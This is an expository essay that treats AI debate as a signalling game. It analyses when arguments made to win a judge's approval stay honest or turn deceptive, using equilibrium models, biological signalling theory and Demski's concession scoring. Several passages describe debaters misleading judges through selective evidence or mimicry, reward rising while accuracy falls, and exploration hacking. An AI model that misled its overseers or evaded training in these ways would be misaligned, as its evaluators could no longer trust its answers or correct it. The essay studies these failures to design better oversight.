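# When arguments chosen to win a judge's approval are honest, and when they deceive

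## Argument before a judge as a signalling game

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people find too hard to judge unaided. Two systems answer the same question and argue about it in front of a judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training uses that verdict as the reward, which makes the winning way of arguing more common. Like other methods that train on approval, debate uses a judge's opinion of an answer in place of a direct measurement of whether the answer is right.

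The judge in a debate cannot see the right answer directly and has to rely on the arguments, but the argument for a false claim may look as good as the argument for a true one. Economists and biologists study similar problems. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability and relies on the degree, and a predator cannot taste an insect in advance and relies on its stripes. An applicant who can get the degree without the ability, or an insect that can grow the stripes without tasting bad, may benefit. Signalling theory explains when such signals stay reliable, and most of it also applies to arguments.

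### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one agent's win is the other's loss), and training raises each agent's probability of winning. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

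Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A full treatment of the question would cover beaches, prices, the month and every other destination, but the judge only has to weigh the one line of argument that two motivated opponents picked out. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice who cannot assess a single move can still tell who won by counting the score at the end. Complexity theory shows that, under idealised assumptions, a weak judge can settle very hard questions this way.

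Unlike a courtroom or a school debate, the proposal doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. Each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the true one. The proposal also differs in that an agent needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to deserve the win, however many good points the case contains.

### Why a verdict used as reward is selection

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* describes such training literally, as a process that selects behaviour, whereas people often describe it as offering the debater a prize to pursue. A model acts through many episodes, a separate procedure scores them, and gradient descent then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The model ordinarily never sees the score. The essay compares this to a breeder keeping the dogs that sit on command, rather than an owner giving a dog biscuits. On this account, training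 also strengthens any behaviour that the judge approved only because the judge lacked knowledge, and it can do so even if the model never intended to deceive.

A simple equation makes the point exact. Suppose a debater has several ways of arguing, uses way $i$ with probability $q_i$, and wins with it at rate $r_i$. Write $\bar r$ for the debater's average rate of winning. Then

$$\dot q_i = q_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

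Each way of arguing spreads in proportion to how far it beats the average. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe traits that spread because the organisms carrying them leave more offspring. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a paper on training a class of language models, derives the same equation for reward-driven training, with the caveat that the equation idealises what standard training algorithms do.

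If a sound way of arguing wins 60 per cent of the time and a slick, unsound one wins 70 per cent, the ratio of slick to sound arguments grows in proportion to $e^{0.1t}$. If the slick way begins as one argument in a hundred, the two are equally common at about $t = 46$, and after that the sound way keeps declining. Truth affects this outcome only through the winning rates, and so only as far as the judge's verdicts follow it. In experiments with an AI judge and no opposing debater, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

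Selection works only on behaviour that occurs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats training as a contest among patterns inside the model, suggests that many current models probably finish training without some cheats that the reward would favour, because they never tried them. A weakness in the judge may therefore go unexploited for a long time, and training will never reinforce an excellent rebuttal that no debater produces.

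### The sender, the judge and three kinds of equilibrium

A signalling game has two players, a sender and a judge, whom game theorists usually call the receiver. Chance first draws the sender's *type*, which is whatever the sender privately knows or is. The sender then chooses a signal. The judge sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the signal and the action.

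Suppose an AI system has written a patch for a security hole in a program and claims that the patch closes the hole. The system knows whether the claim is true, and in the signalling game this is the system's type. The judge is a manager who does not read code and must accept or reject the claim. The system can send either a bare assurance or a walk-through, which goes through the code in detail and argues that each attack fails. The system can also write a persuasive walk-through for a broken patch, but it has to avoid revealing the hole.

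The sender gains 1 if the manager accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. A walk-through subtracts $k_T$ from the sender's gain if the claim is true and $k_F$ if it is false. The manager gains 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the manager accepts only claims that are more likely true than false. Initially, 40% of claims are true.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. A manager who sees a walk-through must also estimate the chance that the claim is true from how often true and false claims actually come with one. Three kinds of equilibrium matter here.

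In a **separating equilibrium** the types send different signals. Senders with true claims give a walk-through, senders with false claims give a bare assurance, and the manager accepts exactly the claims that come with a walk-through. This equilibrium exists if $k_T \le 1 \le k_F$. A sender with a broken patch could copy the walk-through and win acceptance, but doing so would cost at least as much as acceptance is worth. This cost of deviation keeps the signal honest, even if the walk-through costs honest senders nothing.

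In a **pooling equilibrium** all types send the same signal. Every claim arrives with a bare assurance, so the manager's estimate stays at the original 40 per cent and the manager rejects them all. The manager would trust a walk-through no more than an assurance, so nobody writes one. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes the same behaviour in a general model, where the receiver, here the judge, ignores the signal and does whatever suits the more likely state of the world.

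The **hybrid equilibrium** arises when copying a walk-through takes a little effort. Let that effort be $k_F = 0.25$ for a false sender, and let a true sender's effort be $k_T = 0.1$. If the manager accepted every walk-through, every false claim would come with one. Walk-throughs would then not distinguish true claims from false ones, and the manager would do better to reject them. But if the manager rejected them all, nobody would write them. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe how such a cycle can balance, in their case between a hungry or healthy child and a parent with food. Both sides mix their strategies. In the patch example, all 40 true claims and 40 of the 60 false ones carry a walk-through. A claim with a walk-through is therefore equally likely to be true or false, so the manager is indifferent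 between accepting and rejecting it, and accepts one in four. A false sender who writes a walk-through has a one-in-four chance of gaining 1 and puts in effort worth 0.25, and so breaks even.

Those 40 false claims are a case of mimicry because they carry the signal that judges have come to accept from true claims. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, call a signal deceptive when the sender gains from it and the receiver does worse than expected.

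Debate differs from this game in three ways. First, it has two senders with opposed interests, and each chooses which answer to defend, so we have to ask whether a debater can ever gain by defending a false one. Second, the reward depends only on the verdict, so the main deterrent to a false argument is the chance that the opponent exposes it and wins. Third, the judge may not adapt. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest treating the judge as part of the rules of the game and not as a player in it. This is realistic for a model whose parameters stay fixed while the debaters train, but it removes the judge's adjustment, which kept the hybrid case in balance. A manager who once learned that walk-throughs go with working patches, and never revises that belief, will end up accepting all 100 claims, 60 of them false.

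### True statements, informative signals and correct verdicts

Any of three things can be true without the others: the debater said nothing false, the judge learned something, and the judge decided correctly. It is easy to wrongly infer the second from the first, and the third from the second.

A statement's literal truth is separate from what a judge can infer from it, which depends on who would make the statement. "The patched program passes all its tests" may be true of both a working patch and a broken one, if no test covers the vulnerability. When senders with either kind of patch say it, the judge can infer nothing from it. "No attacker could ever get past this" is an exaggeration about any patch, but if only senders with working patches dare to write it, a judge who sees it can correctly infer that the patch works.

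A signal is informative if different types of sender send it at different rates, so that it ought to change the judge's estimate. In signalling theory, a signal is honest when the judge can correctly infer the sender's type from it. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of honesty, which concerns the speaker. Much writing on AI equates honesty with saying what one believes, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that this is insufficient because norms of honesty depend on the speaker's social role. The signalling definition doesn't depend on belief or social role, so it can apply even to a wasp's stripes.

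A verdict is correct if it matches the truth, whatever produced it. Suppose 60 patches in 100 worked and all senders, good and bad, wrote walk-throughs. A manager who accepted everything would be right 60 times but would learn nothing from the walk-throughs. In the hybrid equilibrium, the signals are informative but don't make the manager's verdicts more accurate overall. A bare assurance proves the claim false, and a walk-through raises the probability that it is true from 40 to 50 per cent. The manager accepts 10 true claims and 10 false ones, and rejects 30 true and 50 false, so 60 verdicts in 100 are right, the same number as if the manager had rejected everything unread.

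For AI debate, the most important of these gaps is between true statements and true beliefs, and Irving and colleagues built a small game that isolates it. Two programs see an image of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit of its choice. They take turns revealing a total of six bright pixels to an image classifier, which sees nothing else and rules for whichever of the two digits it finds more likely. Every revealed pixel is genuine, so neither side can lie about the evidence. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the proposal, describes one game in which the image shows a 5 and Alice argues for a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where the stroke could pass for part of a 6. Bob answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none, and wins.

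The dishonest side won 11.1 per cent of such games. Its wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because debaters could show only bright pixels. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow it. The classifier had also learned to read digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it read the debaters' pixels the same way, although a debater had chosen each one to help its own case. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model likewise ignores how the evidence was selected, and they measure the distance between the winning answer and the true one, which they call the debate error. Banning lies does little to prevent selective evidence. In *Verification Required* (2026), a language model that could no longer fabricate started leaving out whatever hurt its case.

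### What could keep winning arguments honest

Whether an argument before a judge separates true claims from false ones depends on the cost of a false argument, how well the judge reasons, and what anyone can check. In the patch example, the cost is $k_F$, and the manager is the judge. A manager who reasons well would ask which tests the program passed. Checking the claim would mean running the attack.

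These conditions reinforce one another, because checking and a capable judge are mostly what put a debater who argues falsely at a disadvantage. The possibility of a check may be enough. In another game from the 2018 paper, two debaters argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Alice can describe a pixel's colour without revealing it. If Bob knows the description is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so if he lets it pass, he in effect concedes the point. The mechanism fails when nothing can be revealed. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

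On the judge's side they expect a threshold of competence, above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above it. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater who starts from a popular falsehood may be hard to dislodge. (If a message costs nothing and nobody can check it, economists speak of cheap talk, which has a theory of its own.)

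The proposal depends on one claim about these conditions, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that may be true in some settings and false in others, which experiments would have to determine. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play training, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, will come close to such an equilibrium.

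Whether debaters are honest at equilibrium and whether training reaches equilibrium are separate questions that need separate evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a revised set of debate rules, counts the rules a success if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. This criterion concerns where training would settle. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The developer would have to show that the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases near equilibrium, and separately that training had got there. The second claim could fail through what they call exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying some high-reward strategies and so keeps training from reinforcing them.

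It could also fail without such evasion. Irving and colleagues imagine a cycle in which both agents become honest, get worse at exposing lies for lack of practice, and then one goes back to lying and wins. They knew of no theory that rules this out. How easily training settles may depend on the kind of equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules under which honest play is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator rules guarantee only that Bob has a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies. That reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, so Bob may have to find a new one each time Alice changes her lie. According to the 2026 paper, this is likely to make training much less stable.

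## Theory of costs: what must make false argument unprofitable

### When words cost nothing

Even cheap talk can inform a judge who wants the same outcome as the sender. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a firm with two jobs, one demanding and one undemanding. Sally knows her own ability and the firm doesn't. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she tells the truth and the firm believes her, because a lie would put her in a job she would dislike. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. With Farrell and Rabin's numbers, the firm then does best to give everyone the undemanding job, so an able Sally loses out because she can't make a true claim credible.

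Most conflicts of interest are less extreme, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes these intermediate cases. Suppose the AI system from the previous section writes a security patch whose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The manager wants an accurate estimate of the quality, while the system wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount $d$. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the manager's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

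The system cannot credibly report the exact quality, because if the manager believed exact reports, the system would always report a quality $d$ too high. Vaguer reports can be credible. If $d = 0.1$, the system can call patches below 0.3 "poor" and the rest "good". The manager estimates 0.15 on hearing "poor" and 0.65 on hearing "good". With a patch of quality 0.2, the system does best if the manager estimates 0.3. Calling the patch "good" would produce an estimate of 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the system does better by truthfully calling it "poor".

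Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on cheap talk, gives the equation for the cutoffs between messages in this example:

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4d.$$

Each interval is therefore $4d$ longer than the one below it. With $d = 0.02$ the system can use up to five messages, with cutoffs at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. With $d = 0.1$ it can use two, and from $d = 0.25$ upwards its words carry no information at all. The highest claims, which the system most wants the manager to believe, are also the vaguest. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model divides the range into intervals like this. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

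A debater wants the judge to be as confident as possible in its claim and to accept it, whether the claim is true or false. If the judge accepted one of two available messages more often, debaters with true claims and debaters with false claims would all send that one, and the judge would learn nothing from it. So in equilibrium all the messages in use must win equally often, and a judge who has to accept or reject would do just as well to ignore them.

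There are exceptions when the judge has more than one thing to decide. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains the same from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer which one is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) write more generally, in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, that a sender whose aims don't depend on the truth "gains credibility by degrading self-serving information". The seller does this by ranking the goods without claiming that either is excellent. An AI system could likewise rank two patches honestly and leave open whether either is safe.

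Even this may be fragile. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) finds that persuasion is generically impossible if the sender has small random preferences of its own that are statistically independent of the receiver's. For example, a seller who slightly preferred to get rid of one good would recommend that one.

Adding a second sender can help if some verdict is bad for both. The judge asks both senders, believes them when they agree, and gives the bad verdict when they disagree. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders", and it makes complete honesty an equilibrium. But the judge in a win-or-lose debate has no such verdict, since one debater's loss is the other's win.

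### The separating condition

A costly action may be credible when words alone aren't. If a firm asked applicants how good they were, all of them would say they were good, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that education could solve this problem even if it taught nothing useful.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler, 2008), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example. An able worker produces 3, a less able worker produces 1, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Education doesn't change output, but it costs the able worker 1 and the less able worker 3. The able worker gets an education, earns 3 and keeps 2, which is more than the 1 that employers pay the uneducated. The less able worker would also earn 3 with an education but would keep nothing, so this worker does better to stay uneducated and earn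 1.

The same reasoning gives the condition from the patch example, with approval now worth $b$ instead of 1. The judge can trust a convincing case if making it pays for a true claim, at cost $k_T$, but not for a false one, at cost $k_F$:

$$k_T < b < k_F.$$

If $k_F$ is above zero but below $b$, the result may be a hybrid equilibrium, in which some false claims get through.

The cost of a false case can include the risk of punishment. Suppose approval is worth 10, faking a convincing case takes effort worth 2, and a sender who gets caught pays a penalty of 20. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, then

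$$k_F = 2 + 20p,$$

which exceeds 10 only if $p$ is above 0.4. More generally, with effort $e$ and penalty $F$, honesty requires

$$p > \frac{b - e}{F}.$$

Doubling the penalty to 40 halves the detection chance needed, to 0.2. With a penalty below 8, even certain detection wouldn't be enough.

The calculation assumes that the sender keeps the approval after getting caught. If exposure also cancels the approval, the expected payoff from the false case is $10(1-p) - 2 - 20p$, and a detection chance above about 0.27 makes it unprofitable. For the same penalty, catching a false argument before the verdict deters more than catching it afterwards.

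Checks that wrongly punish true claims also raise $k_T$. A checker that punished half of all true claims would add 10 to the cost of arguing for one, and honest senders would have no reason to make their case. A checker therefore needs a large difference between the rates at which it punishes false and true claims.

### Honest signals can be free

Biologists have a related idea, the handicap principle, which holds that honest signals must be costly. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they are wasteful, since only a peacock in good condition can grow and carry a large tail. Many biologists accepted the principle only after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it in 1990.

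Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, set out a version of Grafen's model. A male of quality $q$, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, sends a signal of strength $s$. A female responds with strength $r$, and her best response equals his quality. His payoff is

$$r^{0.3}\,q^{s}.$$

The factor $r^{0.3}$ is his benefit from her response. The factor $q^{s}$ is his viability, which falls as the signal gets stronger, and faster for a male of low quality. In the equilibrium where the worst males don't signal, the best male signals at a strength of about 0.59. He keeps 88 per cent of his viability, and the female's stronger response multiplies his benefit by about 1.5. A male of quality 0.2 who copied him would get the same response but keep only 39 per cent of his viability, so copying would leave him worse off.

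In this model, all but the worst males bear a cost for their honest signals, and biologists took this cost to be a general requirement for honesty. Lachmann and colleagues showed that it comes from the particular formula $q^s$. Their toy example uses a different cost: a male can signal any quality up to his own at no cost, but signalling a higher quality kills him. All males then signal their true quality, and none bears a cost. The cost of exaggerating doesn't have to be so extreme, since a smooth cost curve can also make honest signals almost costless if it bends sharply at the honest signal.

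As in the patch example, the cost of deviation deters lying, and honest senders may incur a much smaller cost or none. A biologist who measures only the costs of honest animals' signals therefore learns little about why those signals are honest.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for a much wider class of games. Suppose a chick begs for an amount of food $z$, and its parent does best to give $\hat z$, which depends on how hungry the chick really is. The chick's benefit $B(z)$ is still rising at $\hat z$, so it wants more. The proof finds every smooth term $T$ that, when added to the benefit, would make the chick want exactly $\hat z$:

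$$T = D - B'(\hat z)(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac12 B''(\hat z)+\varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

$\varepsilon$ is a positive number. The linear term cancels the chick's gain from asking for slightly more, and the squared term makes its payoff peak at $\hat z$. The constant $D$ sets the cost of an honest signal. It can differ from chick to chick, but it doesn't depend on how much a chick asks for, so it doesn't affect whether a chick gains by exaggerating. $D$ can therefore be a cost, zero, or a benefit, in which case the signal helps the sender whatever the receiver does.

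In the patch example, writing a walk-through might help the system find its own mistakes, and $k_T$ would then be negative. Honesty would still require $k_F$ to exceed the value of approval.

### The dispute over handicaps

Biologists disagree about how much of the handicap idea still holds after this correction. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues reject the handicap principle as a claim about all honest signals. They keep what they call the handicap hypothesis, which is that signals can be honest because they cost some senders more than others, while honest senders also bear a substantial cost. In their account, honest signals cost almost nothing if the cost rises sharply where a signal becomes dishonest, and a lot if it rises gradually, so the difference between low-cost and high-cost signals is one of degree.

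They also point out that a signal can be honest even when its cost is the same for every sender, if the benefit differs. Loud begging may expose a hungry chick and a well-fed chick to the same danger from predators. But the hungry chick gains more from a given amount of food, so begging can be worth the danger for it but not for the well-fed chick.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, want to discard the handicap hypothesis along with the principle. They argue that honesty depends on the trade-off each sender faces between its investment in a signal and the return on it, and that the cost paid by honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient. If animals in better condition get a larger return from the same investment, they invest more, and their signals reveal their condition. If every sender faces the same trade-off, they expect deception.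 For example, an edible butterfly will grow a toxic butterfly's wing pattern if it can do so with the same investment and return.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Zachar works, summarizes the published theory in *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* The summary also covers animals close to death, for which exaggerating may become worthwhile because they have little future to protect.

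Much of this dispute is about what to call a handicap. Both sides accept that a signal can be honest without burdening the sender, and that faking must lose the faker more than it gains. Both accounts imply that, in AI debate, making arguments harder to make doesn't make them more honest unless the added difficulty falls mainly on false arguments. A rule that every debater must submit a fifty-page case would raise $k_T$ along with $k_F$, and it could drive out true claims as easily as false ones.

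### When exaggeration has a price

Many claims can be exaggerated a little or a lot, and a bigger lie usually carries a bigger cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. The cost could be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. The main result is inflated language, in which almost every sender claims to be better than it is.

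Without a penalty for lying, the system that does best when the manager's estimate is 0.1 too high could only say "poor" or "good". If it is penalized by the square of the distance between its claim and the truth, then in one equilibrium of Kartik's model it makes a different claim for every quality below about 0.86. Most of these claims are about 0.1 too high. For example, the system describes a patch of quality 0.5 as a 0.6, and the manager, who expects this, correctly reads 0.6 as 0.5. Above 0.86 the system calls every patch perfect, because there are no higher claims left to distinguish the best patches.

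The manager isn't fooled, but the system keeps exaggerating because if it truthfully described the patch as a 0.5, the manager would take it for a 0.4. The higher the cost of lying, the closer the system's claims are to the truth. When that cost is very low, nearly all patches end up in pools whose literal description is "perfect".

These inflated claims are lies that don't deceive. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) also separates lying from deception. But the claims are harmless only while the judge discounts them by the right amount. A fixed judge that has learned to discount claims by 0.1 will overrate them once debaters exaggerate by 0.3, and will underrate the claims of a debater that doesn't exaggerate.

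Kartik shows that the possibility of a credulous judge, who takes every claim at face value, can restrain exaggeration much as a cost of lying does. If a sender does best when the judge's estimate is 0.6, claiming 0.9 is risky because a credulous judge would believe it. But this restraint disappears when a higher estimate is always better for the sender, as it is for a debater.

### Where a debater's costs could come from

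Arguing a false case could leave a debater worse off than arguing a true one because it takes more effort, because the opponent may expose it, or because it damages the debater's reputation.

Effort is probably the weakest of these. Lachmann and colleagues point out that once someone has learned a language, most sentences take about the same effort to produce. A language model can likewise write a false paragraph with about as little computation as a true one. Finding a false paragraph that convinces the judge may take more searching, but if the reward depends only on the verdict, the extra searching lowers the reward only if the debater wins less often.

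Production costs also tend to fall over time. Natural selection favours animals that send the same signal at lower cost, and Lachmann and colleagues note that a series of such innovations could destabilise an honest system. Training could similarly make it easier for debaters to argue falsely, since practice at producing convincing cases may also help them produce convincing false ones.

Exposing false claims is more promising. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow, which has a black bib on its throat that signals how well it fights. The bib takes little to grow, but other sparrows can test the signal by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds that fight less well than their bibs indicate. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in the offspring. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use signals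 that take little to produce where their interests coincide or where the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

Penalties that the listener imposes suit language particularly well because they can apply to a whole sentence. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a person asking a relative for food with words for "goat", "apple", "one" and "two". If using the word "two" carried a penalty large enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, nobody would use it to ask for two apples. A listener who punishes false requests avoids this problem, because the words themselves then need no penalty.

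The penalty doesn't have to depend on whether a statement is literally true either. A buyer whose car does 20 miles to the gallon will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but not with one who promised 10, though both statements were false. A judge could likewise penalise debaters only for statements that mislead in their own favour, including ones that are literally true.

Reputation depends on people meeting again and talking about one another. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, describes how a single lie can damage a speaker's reputation even among people who never heard it, because gossip spreads news of the lie. Speakers limit the damage by keeping what Marsili calls deniability. A driver offering a bribe may tell a police officer that it might be best to "take care of the ticket here", and can later say that the officer misunderstood. Hedging also reduces the damage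 to a speaker's reputation if a statement turns out to be false, but it makes the statement less persuasive.

A debater in training usually has no reputation to lose. If the training procedure scores each debate separately, an opponent who exposes a lie takes away only the win in that debate. The debater is much like an animal with no future to protect. A developer could show the judge each debater's past record, and the judge could ignore a debater that had often lied. But in self-play both debaters are copies of one model, so they would have the same record, which wouldn't help the judge choose between them.

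### The missing penalty in a win-or-lose debate

The remaining deterrent is exposure by the opponent, but in a win-or-lose debate, a debater who is exposed only loses the debate. In the earlier example, approval is worth 10 and faking takes effort worth 2. Without the penalty of 20, a debater with a false claim earns $10(1-p) - 2$ on average, so honesty requires the opponent to expose the lie more than 80 per cent of the time. If effort doesn't count either, the debater earns $10(1-p)$, which is above zero unless exposure is certain.

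A debater left with the false side therefore always tries to defend it. A larger penalty for losing doesn't change this. If the loser gets $-10$ instead of 0, a debater that concedes also gets $-10$, so arguing for the false side is still its only chance of avoiding the penalty. The dishonest side in the digit game won only 11.1 per cent of the time, but it would never have won by conceding.

The original debate proposal lets each debater choose its answer. If true answers win more often than false ones, a debater does better to choose a true answer at the start, even without a penalty for lying. But win-or-lose scoring gives a debater no reason to concede if it discovers halfway through that its answer is wrong. Its best move would then be to hide the mistake, although the judge would learn most from an admission.

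### Paying debaters to concede

Abram Demski proposed a scoring system that would make conceding worthwhile. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody rebutted it. A debater gains 1 point for convincingly rebutting its opponent and loses 2 points when its opponent convincingly rebuts it. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. Points add up over the debate, so a debater that has lied once can still avoid further losses by stopping.

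In Demski's example, someone finds a hundred-dollar bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The judge is convinced again, and the scores move the other way. The second AI has no honest answer left, so it concedes and loses no more points.

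The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a debate may end before the opponent can reply. Suppose it ends after any given turn with probability $h$. If a rebuttal earned 1 point and being rebutted cost 1, a false rebuttal that the opponent would certainly answer would be worth

$$1 - (1-h) = h.$$

This is always positive, so a debater with nothing true left to say would keep talking in the hope of getting the last word. With a penalty of 2, the false rebuttal is worth

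$$1 - 2(1-h) = 2h - 1,$$

and conceding is better as long as $h$ is below one half.

Demski sees a further advantage in not needing either debater to lie. A developer with a tool that could detect deceptive reasoning inside a model could penalise that reasoning in both debaters, which would add directly to $k_F$. Demski argues that in ordinary zero-sum debate the same penalty might stop training from making progress, because one debater is supposed to find a plausible lie.

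The scheme is weakest where a rebuttal can be persuasive but invalid. Ignoring early endings, if a statement convinces the judge but the opponent then rebuts it successfully with probability $r$, its expected value is $1 - 2r$. For honesty to be the better strategy, $r$ must be above one half for false statements and below one half for true ones. If debaters can find a persuasive but invalid answer to a true statement 60 per cent of the time, a true statement that exposes a lie has an expected value of $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. The honest debater then does better to concede and let the lie stand.

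Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments on the essay and argued that the outcome is worse than under zero-sum rules, where the second debater would at least have challenged the lie. Shah also argued more generally that if every statement, true or false, has a rebuttal that will convince the judge, then nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest play, and no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

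Demski largely agreed, and added a note to the essay acknowledging that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. Even when the scheme works, debaters concede as soon as they can, so training produces few examples of the later rounds in which they would practise exposing lies. Demski still hopes that valid rebuttals are easier to find than invalid ones, so that training might settle on honest play even if a clever enough debater could find a persuasive answer to anything.

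## Theory of mimicry: partly honest equilibria and which ones selection reaches

The separating condition fails if a false case takes some effort to make, but less than approval is worth, as in the earlier example, where approval was worth 10 and a convincing false case took effort worth 2. The result may then be a hybrid equilibrium, as in the patch example. How often false senders copy true ones and how often the judge believes them depend on the payoffs and on how many claims are true.

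### How often false claims copy true ones

Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true. Every true claim comes with a convincing case, and a false claim comes with one with probability $a$. When the judge sees a convincing case, the chance that the claim is true is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,a}.$$

Suppose the judge gains as much from accepting a true claim as it loses from accepting a false one. It will then accept some convincing cases and reject others only if a claim with a convincing case is true with probability exactly one half, which means false senders fake with probability $a = \pi/(1-\pi)$. A false sender will fake some of the time only if faking breaks even. If the judge accepts a convincing case with probability $r$, this means $br = k_F$, so $r = k_F/b$.

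Suppose 25 of 100 claims are true. All 25 true claims and 25 of the 75 false ones ($a = 1/3$) come with a convincing case, and the judge accepts one in five of these cases ($r = 0.2$). A false sender who fakes gets $0.2 \times 10 - 2 = 0$ on average. True senders will make their case only if $k_T$ is no more than 2. If it is 1, they gain 1 on average.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the cost of faking therefore makes the judge more trusting, but it doesn't make false senders more honest, because that cost doesn't appear in the formula for $a$. The following table shows this for 100 claims.

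| Cost of faking | False claims with a convincing case | Share of cases accepted | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 6 | 25 | 60% | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 8 | 25 | 80% | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| above 10 | 0 | 100% | 25 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who gradually raised the cost of faking would therefore see more false claims accepted, until that cost passed 10 and false claims disappeared. Until then, only honest senders would benefit. If their cost stayed at 1, their average gain would rise from 1 to 7, while false senders would still only break even.

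Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found the same pattern in a simplified version of Spence's job market. In the hybrid equilibrium, raising the cost of education makes employers more likely to reward it but doesn't change the share of less able workers who get it.

The judge's stakes do affect how often false senders fake. If the judge loses five times as much from accepting a false claim as they gain from accepting a true one, they need five true cases for every false one, and $a$ falls to 1/15. Only 5 of the 75 false claims then come with a convincing case.

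In every hybrid row of the table the judge is right 75 times, which, as in the patch example, is no better than rejecting everything unread. If accepting convincing cases were better than rejecting them, the judge would accept them all, and more false senders would fake until the judge gained nothing from the signals. The signals would still be useful to someone with an option besides accepting or rejecting, such as a reviewer looking for claims to test, who could skip the 50 claims that come without a case.

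### When every false claim passes

The formula $a = \pi/(1-\pi)$ reaches 1 when half of the claims are true. When more than half are true, the judge does best to accept a convincing case even if every false claim comes with one, so all senders make a case and the judge accepts them all. This is a pooling equilibrium with complete mimicry.

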